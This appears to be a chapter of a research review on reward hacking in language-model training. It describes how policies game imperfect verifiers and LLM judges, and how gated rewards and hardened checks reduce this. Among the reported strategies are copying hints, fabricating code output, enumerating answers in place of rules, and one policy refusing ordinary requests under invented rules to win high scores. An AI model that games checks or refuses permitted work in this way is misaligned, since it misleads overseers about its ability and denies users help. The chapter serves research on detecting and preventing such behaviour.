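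### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process mathematically. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. The analysis divides responses into correct ones, hacks (wrong but accepted) and rejected ones, and assumes that the check never rejects a correct response. If $p$ is the share of responses that the check accepts, and $q$ is the share of those that are hacks, then correctness is $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$, but correctness falls whenever

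$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means a rate of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 45%, correctness falls from 42% to 38.5%.

The hacked share grows or shrinks according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H-\bar s_G\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ are the average directions in the model's weights that make correct responses, hacks and rejected responses more likely. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so each update reinforces hacking more when more of the accepted responses are hacks. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the features that separate correct responses from rejected ones are even stronger in hacks. For example, if correct responses tend to be tidier than rejected ones and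 hacks are the tidiest of all, learning to be tidy favours the hacks.

The starting share of hacks therefore affects whether correctness rises or falls during training. In simulations with a small neural network, the check accepted two-thirds of responses at the start. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses, acceptance and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

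Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing each of six digits with a two-digit code. The check looked only at the last code. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last code but at least one error before it, so copying the hint passed the check without solving the task. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to solve the task, to copy the hint and to give answers that fail the check. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with and without a correction based on audits.

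| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Projected correction, every pass audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |
| Plain correction, every pass audited | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 |

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. From the failed audits, the researchers estimate the update that would make hacks more likely, and subtract it from the ordinary update. The projected version first removes the part of this correction that would change the acceptance rate, so any fall in hacks should come with an equal rise in correct responses. The paper calls this *selective control*. When every pass was audited, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% with the plain correction. By the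 end, the plain correction did about as well.

The model had already learned both habits during fine-tuning, so the correction only had to favour one over the other. A model that can't yet solve the task would be harder to correct. The audits were also error-free, and every accepted response had a chance of being audited.

However, Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone cannot reveal hacks, so a monitor needs some information beyond the check. Two tasks can share a check even though every accepted response is correct in one and some accepted responses are hacks in the other. The check gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same logs. A monitor that reads only the logs must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both. The proof does not rule out a monitor that also uses knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a blank answer is never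 right.

Developers can audit only some of the passes. If a failed audit only cancels the reward, the trick in the earlier example earns 1 minus the audit rate on average, so developers would have to audit more than 40% of passes to give honest attempts a higher average reward. If they audit 25% and subtract 4 from the reward for each failed audit, the trick's average reward is zero. The correction also divides each failed audit by the audit rate, so lower rates make the estimate noisier.

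### Errors that repeat

A policy can learn to exploit an error only if the error is predictable. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on coding tasks with verdicts that were wrong at random. The best unit-test score was 0.892 with 5% false accepts and 5% false rejects, and 0.869 with 30% of each. The score still reached 0.781 with 50% of each, where the verdicts carry no information, so a large part of it must have come from something else. Most settings had only one run.

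Systematic errors in a check can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built faults into a check for decimal arithmetic. Random errors and systematic false rejects mostly delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid answers that the check wrongly rejected. Systematic false accepts were worse. When the check accepted near misses, its false accept rate climbed to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the reward, and learning stalled.

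The researchers also tried checks that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was a polite opener, the model added it to otherwise normal working, and accuracy plateaued below its usual level. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code with made-up output, and accuracy collapsed almost to zero. A check's starting false accept rate did not predict the outcome. One check led to collapse, while another with strictly more errors led only to a plateau.

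*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found false accepts more harmful than false rejects. In its tests on explaining access-policy decisions, the same increase in error did 2.3 times as much damage when a check accepted too much as when it accepted too little.

But repeatable false accepts don't always become more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python tasks, using either their original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred generated ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and found that about 48% had real bugs, while the rest reflected quirks of the test suites. The share of these false accepts did not grow over 400 training steps. On held-out tasks, the model trained with the generated tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher.

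Hidden tests made the reward more accurate, since the original suite had inflated it by 8.4 points. But they did little to improve the models' ability in this experiment, which used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might find more to exploit.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for such conflicting results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a check that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. This kept the check's error rate fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted responses were hacks. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all the problems shared one.

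Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a check that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and a check that rejects it makes it less likely. An error that only one check accepts therefore tends to die out. This effect disappeared when the researchers gave each problem its own weights.

The 16.0% figure is weak evidence that shared errors grow, because results varied widely between runs and the median was 11%. But at three times the learning rate, the hacked share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. In every setting where training remained stable, there was more hacking when more problems shared the error.

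This may explain why Zhang's results differ from those of Egashira and colleagues. A bug that passes three weak tests on one task usually fails the tests on the next, while a magic word works on every problem. This also suggests which faults to fix first. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. The check tested only whether the rule labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass any task of this kind by listing the eastbound trains one by one. When the researchers trained two copies of a model, one with this check and one with a stricter check, only the copy trained with the weaker check learned to list the trains.

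The stricter check tests the rule on a copy of the task with every train and car renamed. A real rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", still works, but a list of names does not. This resembles a hidden test, but it targets the difference between a rule and a list instead of just adding more examples.

The trick was also more common on harder tasks. Across all the models tested, it appeared 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. With GPT-5-mini, it appeared 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

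### Predicting the first loophole

When a model acts as judge, its loopholes can be much cruder. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds, including empty or meaningless answers, bare claims of being correct, formatting tricks and text addressed to the grader. Let $\hat p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that use an exploit, and FPR the judge's false accept rate for it. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step, called the *exposure*, is

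$$256 \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

An exploit that appears in 4% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1, while one that appears in 0.3% of responses and gets past it 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.7. The first should spread sooner, even though the judge catches it at a higher rate.

The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these exploits unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added them to the fine-tuning data in controlled amounts, then trained the policy with GRPO on maths problems. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In six further runs, the researchers added only two exploits, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors.

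| Prediction | First exploit named, main runs | First exploit named, two-exploit runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge's false accept rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 |
| Policy's tendency alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 |

Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation, with the delay roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one exploit with a rule and predicted which of the others would appear first. They were right in three runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted exploit only slightly more often than the policy's ordinary answers, so it offered little advantage.

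Exploitation did not take hold in any run on easy problems, even where exposure was high. On hard problems, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. Exploitation also did not take hold in the three control runs without added exploits, or in any run with xVerify, a small model built for checking answers, which accepted each exploit on at most 0.4% of problems.

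The xVerify result shows that a better judge can help, but ordinary accuracy is a poor way to choose one. The researchers compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it came from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run, because the more accurate judge was more vulnerable to certain exploits.

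Exposure predicts only which exploit a model learns first. Later in several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often replaced it. Blocking the winning exploit, tried in two runs, delayed the next one by only 10 or 20 steps, and vetoes for known exploits share this limitation. The method also covers only kinds of exploit that someone has already listed. The added exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than in a normal dataset, though the two-exploit runs used a more realistic 3% to 3.8%.

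### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons about a response before scoring it might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general chat requests, where no program can check the answer. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on the scores it gave, from 0 to 9. Some of these judges learned to give a score directly, while others also learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning (distillation). The researchers then trained policies against each judge and used the gold standard to score the policies' responses.

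| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard before policy training | Gold-standard result for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| The same, with gold-standard rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, no distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, distilled | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled | 89.3 | High scores |

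Nearly all the policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the top score from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training was again a poor predictor of the gold-standard scores of policies trained with it. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, yet policies trained with it had much higher gold-standard scores.

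Those scores were false accepts. They climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of the policies and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited invented rules as the reason, and added text praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

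The strategy also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A policy trained with a pairwise judge used a related strategy, inventing requirements that only its own response met. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

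The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges prevent hacking. A judge trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning probably learned some of the same blind spots, so the policy's tricks worked on both, just as they can on a panel of judges. People discovered the problem by reading the responses. More reasoning by the judge did raise gold-standard scores, but the same tricks can inflate those scores, so we can't use them to measure how much the policies really improved.

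### Repairing the check

Developers can look for false accepts before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests checks directly with unusual inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a correlation of 0.80 with where training later gave false rewards. Sampling finds errors the model already makes, while fuzzing can find ones it hasn't tried yet.

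Other faults appear only during training. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the model judging them. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

A repair can also make a check too strict. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) has one model attack a check and another repair it, and keeps the repair only if an honest attempt at the task still passes. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues extend this approach in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026). They first run the check in a separate workspace that the agent can't alter. Each repaired check must then pass a review, accept known good solutions and leave the task solvable in a fresh attempt. The next attack targets the repaired check.

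A weaker model made the repairs, and stronger models tested them. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results on 102 command-line tasks as a share of attempts.

| State of the check | Attacks that succeed, check hidden (%) | Attacks that succeed, check visible (%) | Honest attempts that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9 | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| Separate workspace only | 30.1 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| One round of repair, without safeguards | 18.6 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
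| One round of repair, with safeguards | 24.5 | 83.3 | 93.8 |
| Repeated repair, with safeguards | 12.1 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Without the safeguards, a single round of repair blocked more attacks but also rejected more honest attempts. Repeated repair with safeguards did better on both measures. Still, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attacks when it could read the check. A policy in training usually can't read the check, but it gets thousands of attempts and a reward for each success, so the figure for a hidden check may understate the risk. Zeng and colleagues measured deliberate attacks by finished models and did not train a policy against the repaired checks.

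## Experiments that compare gates with weighted sums

Li and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why a weighted sum favours the easier of two signals, then test the explanation by training language models on maths and code. They compare their conditional reward with sums and several other rules.

### An easy signal and a hard one

The mathematical model has one prompt and a policy that can respond in three ways. One response earns nothing. The other two, called *easy* and *hard*, each have probability $\eta$ of earning both the primary signal, such as correctness, and the secondary signal, such as brevity. When a response doesn't earn both, the easy one earns the secondary signal alone, while the hard one earns the primary signal alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise earns nothing.

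The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Its last column gives each response's average value to a developer who cares nine times as much about correctness as about brevity.

| Response | Both signals | Primary only | Secondary only | Neither | Equal-weight sum | Value to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Hard | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% | 0.505 | 0.83 |

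The hard response is correct 91% of the time and the easy one 10% of the time, yet the sum pays slightly more for the easy one, because the hard response sometimes earns nothing. For a rule $f$ that treats the two signals alike, the gap in average reward is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big)$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1 and the rule gives a higher reward for one signal than for none. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the policy to the easy response from any starting policy. With their conditional reward, the policy instead settles on the hard response as long as $\rho$ is above zero.

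The theorem establishes where training ends but not how long it takes. If the policy starts with a 45% chance of giving the hard response and a 5% chance of giving the easy one, the hard response first becomes more common, and the easy one takes over only after about 10,000 updates. Other settings need a million updates, far more than a language model gets. The theorem also does not cover methods that standardise each signal separately, such as GDPO. In the same model, training with such a method ends on the easy response when $\eta$ is 0.1 but on the hard one when $\eta$ is 0.2.

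### What happens to a small weight

Giving the secondary signal less weight has no effect in GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9, brevity has a weight of 0.1, and each group has eight answers. A single short, wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven are long and wrong, but −0.08 if one of those seven is correct.

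Groups in which every answer is wrong are more common on harder prompts. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 0.4% if it solves the problem half the time.

For signals that never occur together, Li and colleagues calculated how large the secondary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before the mathematical model ends on the easy response.

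| Success rate of hard response | GRPO, policy starts mostly hard | GRPO, policy starts mostly easy | No division by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | any fraction below 1 | any fraction below 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none found | 0.3 |

A sum is safe under GRPO when the hard response usually succeeds. At success rates of 0.75 or higher, any secondary weight smaller than the primary weight works. At 0.2 or below, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too large. A normal training set contains both kinds of prompts, and the same weight applies to all of them.

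### Choosing the primary signal by drift

Developers usually know which signal matters most. When that is unclear, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each signal alone for 300 steps, measuring how far each copy has drifted from the original, and choosing the signal that caused the least drift. They reason that gaming an easy signal produces text the original model would rarely write, such as a nine-token answer to a hard problem.

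Drift is the KL divergence per token, measured on text written by the trained copy. In the brevity test on the smaller Qwen model, training on brevity caused 12 times as much drift as training on correctness. The ratio was at least 2.8 in every Qwen test, so the method always selected correctness. If the divergence had been measured on the original model's text, the method would have selected brevity for the larger model, because the original almost never writes the new kind of answer and its text can't show the change.

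Each test run uses about 7.5% as many samples as the main training run. A more serious weakness is that drift can also be low because the model learns nothing from a signal. Suppose one signal checks that the reply is in the user's language, and the model already passes almost every time. Training on that signal would barely change the model, so the method would probably choose it over correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

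### The brevity test

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The primary signal was whether the final answer was correct, and the secondary signal was whether the response was under 200 tokens. The table gives results on 1,498 new problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts, and "correct and short" is the share of individual responses that are both correct and under 200 tokens.

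| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: tokens | 1.7B: correct and short | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: tokens | 4B: correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum weighted 0.9/0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
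| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Signals standardised separately | 0.151 | 9 | 0.137 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Conditional reward | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The conditional reward shortened answers by 33% and 44% and kept most of the gain in pass@4. Most of the other policies stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess. When asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, the model trained on the sum answered 1 in eight tokens, while the model trained on the conditional reward worked through the problem and correctly answered 4. An ordinary KL penalty didn't fix the summed reward. With a coefficient of 0.01 the policy still collapsed, and with a coefficient of 1 it hardly learned anything.

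Pass@4 makes the conditional reward look slightly better than single-attempt accuracy does. The 4B model's single-attempt accuracy was 50.3% after training on correctness alone and 43.8% after training on the conditional reward. The gate also didn't limit brevity to correct answers. Short wrong answers made up about 8% of the 4B model's responses after training on correctness alone and about 37% after training on the conditional reward. Wrong answers were never rewarded for being short, so the model must have generalized brevity from problems where its short answers were correct.

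The set-up also favoured the easy signal. Training cut every response off at 512 tokens, and the untrained models averaged 479 and 497 tokens, so most of their answers must have hit the limit. This would explain why the 4B model scored below the 1.7B one before training. A model that can't finish its solutions has few correct answers to learn from, but it can always learn to give shorter ones.

### Why the minimum failed too

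The minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, yet training with it led to the same nine-token guesses. Comparing the reward each policy earns under its own training rule with what the policy trained with the conditional reward would earn under that rule can help show what went wrong. These are averages for the 4B model, calculated from the published rates.

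| Rule | Policy trained on this rule | Policy trained on the conditional reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Sum weighted 0.9/0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Under the equal-weight sum, guessing earns a higher reward than short working, so the problem is the reward itself. Under the other two rules, guessing earns a much lower one, so those rewards rank the policies sensibly, but training got stuck at a poor policy.

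The minimum's result probably stems from the first few hundred updates. Before training, only 0.3% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and short, so almost every group received no reward. Long correct solutions also received none, although the model could have learned to shorten them later. About a quarter of the few short responses were correct, so answering immediately was the quickest way to increase the reward. Once the policy wrote only nine tokens per response, it no longer produced the short worked solutions that would have received even more reward. The conditional reward avoids this problem by rewarding long correct solutions from the start.

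Li and colleagues' test of a Lagrangian method also supports this account. The method raises the weight on brevity until half the responses are short, then lowers it. In the Qwen runs, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of reaching that target, and training continued on correctness alone. The models' reasoning did not recover, and pass@4 ended at 0.140 for the 1.7B model and 0.222 for the 4B model.

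### A signal that conflicts with correctness

Some correct answers are short, so a policy can satisfy both signals in the brevity test. In a second test, the secondary signal rewarded any negative final answer, though the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. This signal stands in for a flaw in a grader, since no developer would want to reward negative answers in general.

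| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 4% | 0.634 | 4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.026 | 100% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum weighted 0.9/0.1 | 0.040 | 100% | 0.616 | 4% |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 4% | 0.051 | 76% |
| Conditional reward | 0.494 | 3% | 0.632 | 4% |

The sum weighted 0.9/0.1 ruined the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, where it scored within 0.016 of the conditional reward. Li and colleagues estimate the noise in their test scores at about 0.02, so the two methods tied there. The same weights failed on the same 4B model in the brevity test, so finding them safe in one project doesn't show that they will be safe in the next.

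A weight can also look safe only because training stopped before the collapse. On the 1.7B model, every secondary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to collapse, and smaller weights only delayed it. With Qwen3-30B, the equal-weight sum did about as well as correctness-only training for most of the run, but its accuracy then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness-only training. It is unknown whether the 4B model would have collapsed if training had continued past 500 steps.

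Under the minimum, the 1.7B model could earn a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative answer. It learned slowly from those, and its other behavior stayed the same. The 4B model instead learned to give a negative answer about three-quarters of the time.

### Programs that run fast

In the coding experiments, the primary signal was whether a program passed all its tests, and the secondary signal was whether it ran in under 60 milliseconds. The last column for each model gives the share of programs that were correct and faster than a human reference solution.

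| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: mean time (ms) | 1.7B: correct and faster | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: mean time (ms) | 4B: correct and faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 359 | 0.103 | 0.593 | 486 | 0.164 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.096 | 12 | 0.043 | 0.350 | 63 | 0.201 |
| Signals standardised separately | 0.148 | 24 | 0.070 | 0.372 | 49 | 0.208 |
| Conditional reward | 0.355 | 307 | 0.099 | 0.595 | 434 | 0.215 |

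The conditional reward gave clearly the best pass@4. On one problem, the model trained with it replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data, while the model trained on the sum printed a constant without reading the input. The results in the last column are less clear. At 4B, the three combined rewards produced about the same share of fast correct programs, and with only 185 test problems the differences mean little. The gate therefore has no advantage at that size for a developer who can't use slow programs, even correct ones. At 1.7B, the conditional reward produced no more fast correct programs than training on correctness alone.

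When the secondary signal required a program to finish within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, pass@4 fell to 0.000 and 0.108 under the equal-weight sum but stayed at 0.335 and 0.585 under the conditional reward. The coding tests did not include a sum with a small secondary weight.

### Where a sum does as well

The theory predicts that sums do better when the model already succeeds often, and the Llama results partly support this. These models started with about 50% to 55% accuracy on an easier set of problems. In the brevity test, with its 128-token limit, correctness-only training reached 76.6% accuracy on both models. The conditional reward reached 65.7% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.7% on the 8-billion one. On the larger model, the equal-weight sum and the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, and at least 93% of their answers were within the limit, compared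 with 80% for the conditional reward. The Lagrangian method kept accuracy above 60% on both models. Any of these could be the best choice, depending on how much the developer values brevity.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of Wang and colleagues' rule that adds logarithms. With pass-or-fail signals, each logarithm takes only two values, so the total is a rescaled count of the passes, and GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as it does for the equal-weight sum. The runs of these two methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model therefore differed only by chance. One kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, while the other collapsed to bare answers, with accuracy between 26% and 29%. This gap of at least 26 points is a reason to distrust any single run in this setting, including the ones that favour sums.

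When problems are too hard for the model, the collapse can have little effect on accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B reached only 20.1% on the harder problem set when trained on correctness alone. It reached 17.9% with the conditional reward and 17.2% with the sum, even though its median answer with the sum was eight tokens long. In the brevity test on Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model trained with the sum collapsed early, recovered and then oscillated. It ended at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for the conditional reward.

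In the GDPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, a small unconditional length reward matched the accuracy of a full-weight conditional length reward and kept far more answers short. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that hard thresholds did worse than a smooth product on continuous chat scores.

A gate also requires a primary signal, and some pairs of rewards don't have one. *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains a model to produce text that follows a formal grammar, mixes two complementary rewards with an adjustable weight. On all three benchmarks, at least one mixture beat either reward alone. The best weight varied by task, so it had to be tuned, but the equal mixture never did worse than the untrained model. The paper's ablation doesn't test a gate, and it is unclear which reward should have gated the other.

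### Gates on tool use

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge that searches for evidence before choosing the better of two long answers. The reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\mathrm{EM}})\,\lambda\,R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{EM}}$ is 1 if the judge picks the right answer, $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ rewards suitable searches, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The sign factor is zero when the verdict is wrong, so searching then earns nothing.

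Without the tool reward, the judge began skipping searches and lost accuracy. With the tool reward but no gate, it searched far too much, both in training and in testing. Hu and colleagues attribute this to rewarding searches that led to wrong verdicts. Doubling $\lambda$ with the gate in place made no significant difference, which suggests that a gated bonus needs less tuning. But the evidence against the ungated version consists of training curves and a description of the over-searching, with no accuracy figure, so we can't tell whether the extra searches made the verdicts worse or only slower.

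Verma saw a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The reward added the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one to a bonus for using the retrieved text, then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the length limit, suspecting that cut-off answers were the cause, but this only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

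Verma reports that a smooth gate on the secondary terms stopped the hacking. But in the ablations, training on answer overlap alone collapsed by about step 600, while training on the ungated sum did not collapse, though its results declined. The secondary rewards therefore seem to have prevented collapse even without a gate. A variant with a "fixed-weight gate" did worst of the four. The book describes this gate only as constant and not adaptive, and a constant multiplier would make the reward another weighted sum, so the result is difficult to count as evidence for either gates or weighted sums.

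The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus. As a side effect, an agent with a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for spamming the search tool. Verma also warns about tasks where the answer overlap is close to zero on almost every attempt. The gate then keeps the reward near zero, and training gets as little signal as it would with a reward of zero.

The 6.9-point fall in accuracy also calls for some caution. Verma reports two later evaluations of the same trained agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, which gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The book does not explain this 7.7-point difference, which is larger than the fall.

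### A closer look at the proof experiment

Of these ablations, only the one by Tu and colleagues has accuracy figures for a hard gate (45.7%), a soft gate (41.3%) and an ungated sum (39.1%).

The hard gate's figure is an average over three runs that ranged from 43.48% to 47.83%, so it beat the soft gate in every run. But it also used the best of nine parameter settings. The other eight hard-gate settings scored between 39.37% and 42.75%, with an average of 41.6%, so a typical hard gate did about as well as the one soft gate tested. Tu and colleagues instead interpret this overlap as a sign that the ungated rewards score in the same range as the poor hard-gate settings. Deciding between the two interpretations would require tuning the soft gate and the sum as well.

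Tu and colleagues also report that no wrong answers received high reasoning scores under the hard gate. This can't be literally true, because the average reasoning score was 3.89 out of 5, and it could not have exceeded 3.4 if every wrong answer had scored 2 or less. The figure presumably means that wrong answers earned no reward for their reasoning, which a hard gate ensures by definition.

Training used groups of only two responses, so GRPO's advantages depended only on which one scored higher. The judge could give a wrong proof at most 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so if the ungated sum kept the same weights, a correct proof always scored higher than a wrong one. In that case, removing the gate only affected pairs where both proofs were wrong. For those pairs, the gate gave no signal, while the sum reinforced the more plausible proof, which is another instance of the small-weight problem.

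### Weighing the comparisons

The researchers were testing their own methods, which they mostly tuned more than the alternatives. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, except in the 30B runs. Li and colleagues invented the secondary signals for their experiments, and their tables give one result per setting, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. Several of the comparisons also changed other things besides the combination rule, as did the DRO experiment on rejecting groups of responses.

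*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows how easily small gains of this kind can disappear. It compared rewards for intermediate steps with ordinary GRPO in 1,668 runs on six models. On a small Qwen model, one of these rewards beat GRPO after the same number of updates but finished 14.3 points behind it after the same number of generated tokens. Doubling GRPO's initial learning rate came within half a point of the gains from intermediate rewards. Effects of this size could account for a hard gate's four-point lead on 46 proofs.

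Li and colleagues report much larger collapses, which recur across models, tasks and rules. Compared with training on correctness alone, the equal-weight sum lost 34 to 59 points of pass@4 in the Qwen maths tests, about 23 in the test that rewarded fast programs, and about 85 on the Llama models when the secondary signal rewarded negative answers. Compute can't explain these losses, since training with the conditional reward produced shorter answers than correctness-only training and so used less compute per step. These results are strong evidence that an equal-weight sum is dangerous when one signal is much easier to earn.

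These experiments provide less evidence about a carefully designed sum. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of small weights to the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits. Yet every Dr. GRPO run in their experiments used equal weights. The fairest comparison for a gate would be a sum weighted 0.9/0.1 and trained without the division, but the experiments don't include one.
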